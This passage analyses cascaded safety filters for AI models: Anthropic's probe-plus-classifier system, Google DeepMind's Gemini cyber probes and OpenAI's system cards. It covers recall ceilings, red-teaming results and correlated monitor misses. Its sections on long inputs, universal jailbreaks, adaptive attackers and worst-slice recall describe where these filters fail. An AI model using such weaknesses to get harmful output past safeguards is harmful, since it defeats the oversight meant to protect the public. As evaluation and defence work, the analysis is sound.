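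Anthropic's original version of these classifiers added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the previous design in the table adds about as much, the production version adds less than 1%.

### How the production version decides

The probe scores every exchange while the model is writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the language model, and the final score is

0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × language model's score

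When the two stages' scores are averaged, neither stage can easily override the other. In OpenAI's design, by contrast, the reasoning monitor can clear anything the topic classifier escalates.

Anthropic ran the production version on real traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Per million inputs, it would have escalated about 55,000 and refused about 500, so fewer than one in 100 escalations would have led to a refusal.

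The refusal rate of 0.050% is far below the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers, but above the 0.036% for the version with two language models, a difference of about 140 refusals per million requests. The rates come from different periods, so the differences may partly reflect changes in what users asked.

The recall ceiling of this system is the share of harmful exchanges that the probe escalates. Cunningham and colleagues do not report that share. For the version with two language models, they set the first stage's threshold to flag "the vast majority" of attacks from earlier red-teaming, but they do not give a figure for that either.

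### What the red-teaming measured

Anthropic measured how often paid red-teamers found a serious vulnerability, rather than measuring recall. It gave them eight dangerous questions and counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got the protected model to answer at least six in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

The production version had the lowest rate, but that rate is based on a single vulnerability. A count of one is consistent with a true average between about 0.03 and 5.6, so the true rate could be from 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 queries. The top of that range is higher than the 0.0187 measured for the previous design.

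There is better evidence that reading whole exchanges helps. Together, the three systems that do so had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous design's rate. For the two staged systems, Anthropic changed the test conditions by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes should have made the staged systems easier to break, so they do not explain the lower rate.

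The time that red-teamers needed is harder to compare, because some figures are averages and others describe a single attack:

| System | Time to find a vulnerability | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 27 hours on average, for the attacks that answered all eight | 4 |
| Single exchange classifier | 100 hours, for the one attack that answered all eight | 1 |
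| Two language models in stages | 33 hours on average, for all five vulnerabilities | None in the paid programme |
| Probe, then language model | 30 hours, for the only vulnerability | None |

The paid programme found no universal attacks on the version with two language models, but outside experts did, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The production version may also have universal attacks that red-teamers did not find in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing.

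A filter can also miss targets even if neither stage misclassifies anything. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that software bugs could defeat the filter as effectively as jailbreaks, because a bug can disable even an accurate classifier. They recommend testing the system end to end, not just the classifiers.

### Google DeepMind: escalating the middle scores

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* deals with requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model processes the user's input. The system applies the two-threshold rule, and its later stage is a language model with written instructions.

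The system does not examine replies. An input filter can act before the model writes anything, but it cannot catch attacks that become recognisable only in the reply, as some attacks on Anthropic's prompt classifier did. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* lists output probes as future work.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the later stage, the cascade cost about one fiftieth as much as running Flash on every input. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, because sending 8% of inputs to Flash would cut the cost only about 12-fold, even with a probe that costs almost nothing.

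The cascade's gain in accuracy is uncertain because most of the confidence intervals overlap. Flash alone had a weighted error of 2.04% and the chosen probe alone had 2.64%, but their intervals measure different things. The probe's interval shows how much the result would vary if the team trained another 100 probes and picked the best, while Flash's reflects only the limited size of the test set. The team also chose the best settings by trying many thresholds on the test data, which probably makes the cascade look slightly better than it is.

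The cascade did better at every level of spending with Gemini 2.5 Flash as a later stage than with the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks of every kind, including 34% of automatically rewritten attacks, compared with 21% for Flash.

The miss rate also depended on how heavily the team weighted misses when setting thresholds. The team initially counted a miss one fifth as heavily as in its final results, and with the resulting thresholds, the selected type of probe missed 70% of the automatically rewritten attacks instead of 42%.

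### Why long inputs defeat some probes

The Gemini team trained most of its probes on short prompts and tested them on very long ones. It built the long attacks by placing a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of computer code. These are the shares of attacks that each method missed when it decided alone:

| Kind of attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe that averages all tokens | Attention probe | Chosen probe |
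|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 8.6% | 13.7% | 10.0% | 8.6% |
| Very long | 6.1% | 99.1% | 87.9% | 3.0% |
| Spread over several turns | 13.5% | 63.3% | 35.9% | 26.3% |
| Published jailbreak methods | 8.7% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Automatically rewritten | 20.7% | 47.6% | 43.4% | 42.5% |

A harmful 200-token request is about 0.02% of a 900,000-token input, so it barely changes an average over the whole input. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others, but hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens can still outweigh the few harmful ones.

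The chosen probe computes a weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average as the score. This prevents harmless text from diluting the score, but a longer input is also more likely to score high by chance. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens instead missed none of the very long attacks but flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs.

Training an attention probe on long inputs also solved most of the problem. The probe then missed only 1.3% of the very long attacks, but training cost 22 times as much.

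These misses alone do not determine the cascade's recall ceiling, because an attack that the probe misses at its own threshold may still score above the cascade's lower threshold and reach the language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* does not report how many attacks score below that lower threshold. If a probe misses 99% of very long attacks, though, many of them probably do, and the cascade would never pass those to Flash, which catches 94% of very long attacks when it is run on them.

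### The case for a probe on its own

If a probe is good enough, a developer could let it decide alone, without running a second model on escalated exchanges or waiting for its result. A streaming probe, which scores each token as the main model writes it, can also stop a harmful reply partway through.

Cunningham and colleagues needed a probe that could judge unfinished exchanges, but their training labels applied to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe to rate that paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful.

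The training method averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens and weights the error at each position by the exponential of that average. Within one exchange, a position with an average of +2 counts about 150 times as much as one with an average of −3, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has almost no effect on training. The weighting also heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, which matters because a single flag is enough to stop a reply.

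They compared the probe with separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, after setting each to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe, which did better than the smaller of Anthropic's two language-model classifiers and almost as well as the larger one. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

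The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. The test also covered only the first 20,000 tokens of an exchange, so it could not reveal the kind of failure that the Gemini team found on very long inputs.

Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. The team picked the best weights on the test data, which could exaggerate the gain, but equal weights did nearly as well.

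The main argument for keeping a later stage is that a probe on its own needs a much stricter threshold. In Anthropic's production system, the probe can escalate 5.5% of traffic because the language model clears nearly all of it. If the probe decided alone and the system still refused only 0.05%, it could flag only that 0.05%. With bell-shaped scores whose averages for targets and non-targets are d standard deviations apart, the probe's recall would be:

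| d | Probe passes 5.5% to a later stage | Probe flags 0.05% by itself |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | 39% |
| 4 | 99% | 76% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 96% |

If every attack in Anthropic's test would have succeeded without a filter, the 1.4% success rate corresponds to a d of about 5.3, and using the probe without a second stage would lose little. The chosen Gemini probe missed 42% of automatically rewritten attacks while flagging 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, which corresponds to a d of about 2.6. The two probes protect different models from different dangers, but the gap suggests that the right design depends on which attacks a developer expects.

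Omitting a later stage that reads 5.5% of traffic saves little computation. A probe on its own makes most sense where any delay is unacceptable or a developer cannot maintain a second model. For the most dangerous subjects, a later stage is probably worth adding because it allows a looser threshold on the probe.

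## Judging whether the ceiling applies to a safety filter

The recall ceiling applies to a safety filter just as it does to a search engine if the set of outputs is fixed and the filter's clearance is final, because the later stage can then stop only what the filter escalates.

In practice, neither condition is so simple. A filter may score one reply many times before its clearance becomes final. People change what they send once a filter stops them, so the set of outputs isn't fixed. Other protections may also examine what the filter cleared. The proof still holds, but a developer may have measured recall on the wrong unit or the wrong mix of outputs, and so calculated the wrong ceiling.

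### What counts as one input

A filter that scores a reply while the model writes it has several chances to escalate the same exchange. Suppose it scores a harmful exchange 20 times, with a 10% chance of escalating it each time. The chance that it escalates the exchange at least once is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰) if the scores are independent, but only 10% if one feature of the exchange decides all 20. Recall per token or per check is therefore a poor guide to recall per exchange.

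The remedy is to use only the highest score each exchange reaches. The recall ceiling is then the share of harmful exchanges whose highest score crosses the escalation threshold, and the original proof applies unchanged. The false positive rate should also be calculated from the highest scores, because a harmless exchange scored 20 times has 20 chances to cross the threshold.

Counting whole conversations instead of exchanges can change the figure again. Suppose each of 100 conversations contains five harmful exchanges, and the filter escalates one of the five in each. It has found 20% of the harmful exchanges but 100% of the harmful conversations. The 100% figure fairly measures the harm prevented only if the first flag ends the conversation before the user gets any of the other four answers. A filter that judges each exchange separately may also miss a conversation that is harmful as a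 whole but contains no exchange that is harmful alone.

The timing of a flag also matters, because a flag near the end of a reply is little use if the user has already read the dangerous part. In tests on stored attacks, Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point while the model was writing. They note that this may understate how many attacks succeed.

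### Several answers from one person

Someone who wants to cause serious harm may need many answers. Suppose a safety system misses 20% of harmful answers, and a person needs eight. If the misses are independent, the system misses all eight about three times in a million (0.2⁸). If the misses all have the same cause, such as a disguise that always works, the system misses all eight 20% of the time.

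A partial common cause is almost as bad as a complete one. Suppose 5% of people have found something that makes the system miss every answer, and the system independently misses 15.8% of answers to everyone else. The overall miss rate is still 20%, but the system misses all eight answers for about 5% of people. That is about 20,000 times as often as with fully independent misses, and nearly all of those cases come from the common cause.

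Independent misses help the defender only when a person needs every answer and cannot try again. At a 20% miss rate, a person who needs one answer and can make ten attempts gets at least one through 89% of the time if misses are independent, but only 20% of the time if a single shared cause decides all ten. Retrying does make the person easier to detect. With independent misses, collecting eight answers takes 40 attempts on average, and the system stops 32 of them, which gives a developer that reviews accounts after repeated flags plenty of evidence.

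Anthropic's red-teaming required one attack to work on at least six of eight questions, which makes it well suited to finding common causes of misses. If the filter missed each answer independently 20% of the time, six or more would get through only about 0.12% of the time. An attack that passes such a test repeatedly almost certainly exploits a weakness that affects many questions.

### How often different models miss the same things

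A second model may miss many of the same things as the first, though most of the evidence on this comes from ordinary exam questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on two public leaderboards. On the one with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

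Some of that agreement arises because a question has one especially tempting wrong answer. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by estimating how likely other models were to choose each wrong answer. They tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and scored each pair's shared failures on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum. They measured how similar two models' writing was by how much space a compression program saves when it stores their responses together. Pairs with the most similar writing had an average shared-failure score of 0.167, and pairs with the most different writing averaged 0.086, about half as much but still above chance. The score barely changed with whether the responses differed in meaning (0.141 against 0.139).

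*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows that shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A safety system can use that kind of disagreement more easily than a vote can, because it can stop an output whenever any model flags it, but doing so produces more false flags.

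These results are only indirect evidence about safety filters. A safety classifier usually gives a yes or no, so two classifiers that both miss a harmful output have made the same mistake by definition. The relevant measure is how often they miss the same outputs.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often two checks miss the same actions when screening what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two language models each missed 10.5%, and both missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A list of 174 text patterns missed 13.4% alone, but the list and one of those language models both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the misses were independent. Using a language model from a different company brought no clear advantage.

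Yang converts these figures into a number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. Two layers with independent misses give n = 2. The two language models give 1.3, so the second one adds about a third of an independent layer. The pattern list with a language model gives 2.1.

On a set of actions involving cloud services, which its patterns did not cover, the pattern list missed 53%. Extra patterns for cloud services improved its results when tested alone but caught nothing that any three of the four language models had missed together. The pattern list also did not pass Yang's formal test for independence with any of the language models, partly because there were so few joint misses. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks.

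### Escaping past either stage or past both

Yang's checks run side by side, and any one of them can block an action. A harmful action escapes only if every check misses it. In a cascade where the first stage can only escalate and the later stage alone decides, an output escapes if either stage clears it. The effect of shared misses is therefore reversed. Here is what the same pairs would let through in each arrangement, if their errors stayed the same:

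| Pair | Miss rates alone | Either check can block | Both stages must flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 5.2% | 15.9% |
| Pattern list and language model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.3% | 22.7% |

The last column is the sum of the two miss rates minus the joint miss rate, which would otherwise be counted twice. The pair with the more independent misses is much better when either check can block, but worse as a cascade. A cascade that averages the two scores performs between these two arrangements on the outputs it escalates, but it still misses any harmful output that its first stage clears.

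Shared misses may come from the outputs and not from the models. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂ on the same inputs:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the misses, and ρ = 0 gives the simple product. For the two language models above, ρ is about 0.43.

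One study tested seven safeguards around a small open model, using an automated attacker that adapted to each safeguard separately. Even with no safeguard, two runs of the attacker succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Some requests are easier to get answered, whichever safeguard is in place. Yang estimated that difficult cases account for 32% to 62% of the overlap between language models, depending on the method. If difficulty is the main cause of the overlap, replacing one model with a different one will recover fewer misses than a developer might expect.

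### People who adapt to the filter

A test set has a fixed mix of targets, but people trying to get past the filter can change the mix it receives in use. In the earlier test on four slices, 6% of targets had disguised spelling, and the filter found only half of those. If disguised spellings rose to half of all targets and the other three kinds kept their relative sizes, the recall ceiling would fall from 90% to about 71%. The same filter would still have 90% recall on the old test set.

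The filter's recall would still limit the pipeline's, since the pipeline can't stop anything the filter doesn't escalate. But the ceiling would no longer be 90%, and 90% would never have been a guaranteed minimum. Recall on the worst slice is a safer figure for planning, although people may find a kind of target that the test did not include and the filter catches even less often.

Alotaibi and Ahmed found gaps of this sort in practice. One of their activation probes ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one 93% of the time, yet it blocked none of the prompts that an automated attacker had adapted to it. A separate guard classifier cut that attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a second kind of automated attacker, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got 19% of its attacks through.

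They also used measurements of each safeguard alone to calculate what the whole set should let through. Wherever the results were precise enough to compare, the attacker did better against the assembled system than they had calculated. They also calculated that the system would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Both target models date from 2023, and a current system might behave differently, but these results are a reason to be wary of multiplying the miss rates in a system card to estimate the miss rate of the whole system.

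Published tests often don't let attackers fully adapt to the filter. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* calls its hardest test "adaptive red teaming", but a language model rewrote each harmful request only once, without feedback from the probe. The team had first tried a method with repeated feedback, but it did not work significantly better. The paper also reports that its techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

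### Protections that do not depend on the filter

Developers usually combine a filter with other safeguards, an approach called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues that no single AI safety technique is good enough by itself, and compares the approach with nuclear safety, which uses surveillance and emergency plans as well as reliable power plants.

The model's own refusals come before the filter. Suppose people send 1,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses 900 of them. Of the 100 harmful replies it writes, the filter escalates 90, and the later stage stops 81 of those. The other 19 reach users, 10 because the filter cleared them and 9 because the later stage did.

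This system stops 98.1% of the dangerous requests but only 81% of the harmful replies. The 90% recall ceiling applies to the replies, and refusals do not raise it. Refusals alone would stop 90% of the requests without the filter or the later stage, so a high overall figure is weak evidence that the filter works.

Refusals and filters sometimes make up for each other's failures. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 with biological requests, experts who kept trying got harmful answers despite the model's training, but the safety classifier identified the most serious attacks. The system card does not report how many attacks there were or what share the classifier caught.

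A later scan of stored conversations can also find what the filter cleared, but only if it reads those conversations. In the example, it could work in three ways:

- A scan of the escalated conversations finds none of the ten replies that the filter cleared.
- A scan that runs the same later stage on every conversation finds about nine of those ten, but none of the nine that this stage has already cleared.
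- A scan that runs a different classifier on every conversation might find some of both.

Storage can also impose a recall ceiling. OpenAI says that for some business customers with a lot of cybersecurity work, it preserves content that its classifiers have flagged as a severe risk. If that is all it keeps from those customers, no later scan can find harmful content that the classifiers missed.

Reviewing accounts works best against people who need many attempts, because the filter has to flag only some of those attempts. The GPT-5.5 system card says that accounts may go to deeper review when they reach set risk levels in OpenAI's monitoring systems. Such review is only partly independent of the filter, because if a common cause makes the monitors miss everything a person sends, the account never reaches the level that triggers a review. User reports, tips from outside the company and random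 checks do not depend on the monitors in this way.

FAR.AI tested ChatGPT agent and, according to OpenAI, found that its safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could make that monitoring a single point of failure. Several layers that all depend on the same monitor offer less protection than the same number of independent layers.

### Stopping an output and detecting it later

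OpenAI claims that ChatGPT agent's safeguards prevent users from causing severe biological harm in the ways the company considered. It separately claims that if harmful help does reach a user, it will detect this and respond before the misuse leads to severe harm. The filter's recall ceiling limits how many harmful replies the filter and the later stage can stop, but a scan that does not depend on the filter can detect replies the filter missed.

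Late detection is useful only if there is still time to act. OpenAI expects that causing severe biological harm with the model would take weeks or months of persistent use, so banning an account after a few days could still help. There is far less time to act when someone can use a harmful reply immediately.

To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of red-teaming traffic through its review process. Every red-teamer active on those days was queued for human review, and staff banned the accounts. This shows that the process can work from start to finish. But red-teamers send many harmful requests in a short time, so they are probably easier to notice than someone who asks a few careful questions over several months. The system card does not report how many ordinary accounts entered the same queue.

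A miss rate can count outputs as caught when the filter only detected them and did not stop them. In Yang's study, one language model often answered "review", which asks a person to decide. Its miss rate was 1.4% if these answers counted as catches and 9.8% if they counted as failures to stop the action. The lower figure is right only if a person reviews the action before the agent carries it out.

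### A checklist for reading a system card

Suppose a system card reports 96% recall for the first stage and 90% for the later stage, which multiply to about 86%. The following questions help judge whether that is a useful estimate of the pipeline's overall recall. The numbers are invented to show how each answer would change the estimate.

1. **What is one target, and what counts as stopping it?** If the 96% is the share of harmful conversations in which the filter escalated anything at all, many harmful answers may still have reached users.
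2. **What is the filter's recall on harmful content at the threshold used for escalation?** The 96% may refer to a topic, such as biology. If the filter escalates only 92% of harmful exchanges, the recall ceiling is 92%.
3. **What is its recall on the worst slice?** If that is 70%, people who learn to send that kind of request face a ceiling of 70%, not 92%.
4. **Did anyone label a random sample of what the filter cleared?** Finding no harmful exchanges among 10,000 still allows for up to 0.03% of cleared traffic to be harmful. If the system correctly stops 0.01% of all traffic, its recall could be as low as about 25%.
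5. **Did anyone test the whole system with the filter and without it?** If the later stage stops 88% of attacks when it reads everything, and the full system stops 80%, the filter costs eight points of recall. Testers should be able to adapt to each version, since attacks designed for one may not suit the other.
6. **Which other protections examine what the filter cleared?** A scan or account review that starts from the filter's own flags adds much less than one that does not.

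The published documents answer few of the questions about the filter itself:

| | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5.5 (cybersecurity) | Anthropic's production version | Gemini cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of harmful content at the escalation threshold | Not given, only recall of biology content | Not given | Not given | Not given, only miss rates when the probe decides alone |
| Recall on the worst slice | Not given | Not given | Not given | Given for the probe alone |
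| Labelled sample of cleared traffic | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Attacks by people on the whole system | Yes | Yes, but not fully verified | Yes | Not given |
| Same test without the first stage | Not given | Not given | Only for a similar cascade, on stored attacks | On a fixed test set |

In the work behind the GPT-5.5 entry, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal attack after six hours of expert effort. The attack worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not check the final system because the version it received had a configuration problem. OpenAI says the final system blocked all the verified serious attacks from its other red-teaming campaigns. Those campaigns had also helped OpenAI improve the safeguards, so this result does not show how the system would handle new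 attacks.

Anthropic comes closest to testing a cascade under attack with and without its first stage. Its single exchange classifier and its cascade of two language models had almost the same rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the cascade's main classifier had also been updated, which could have masked a loss at the first stage.

Cunningham and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on stored attacks. They used a probe to select which exchanges a classifier would read, then averaged the two scores. This combination let fewer attacks through than the classifier did when it read everything. It also needed about a hundredth of the compute, which implies that the classifier read only about 1% of exchanges. The result is good evidence that a filter need not lower recall when its score also counts towards the final decision, but it does not cover people who adapt to the probe.

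The most useful missing figure is the recall ceiling set by the production probe, which would take very little computation to measure on existing data. Cunningham and colleagues had about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, with grades for how harmful the replies were. The share of harmful exchanges that score above the probe's escalation threshold is the recall ceiling on that set. A developer may have good reason not to publish recall for each slice of the data, because the lowest figure would show attackers where to concentrate. It could publish overall recall and give the per-slice figures to outside evaluators.
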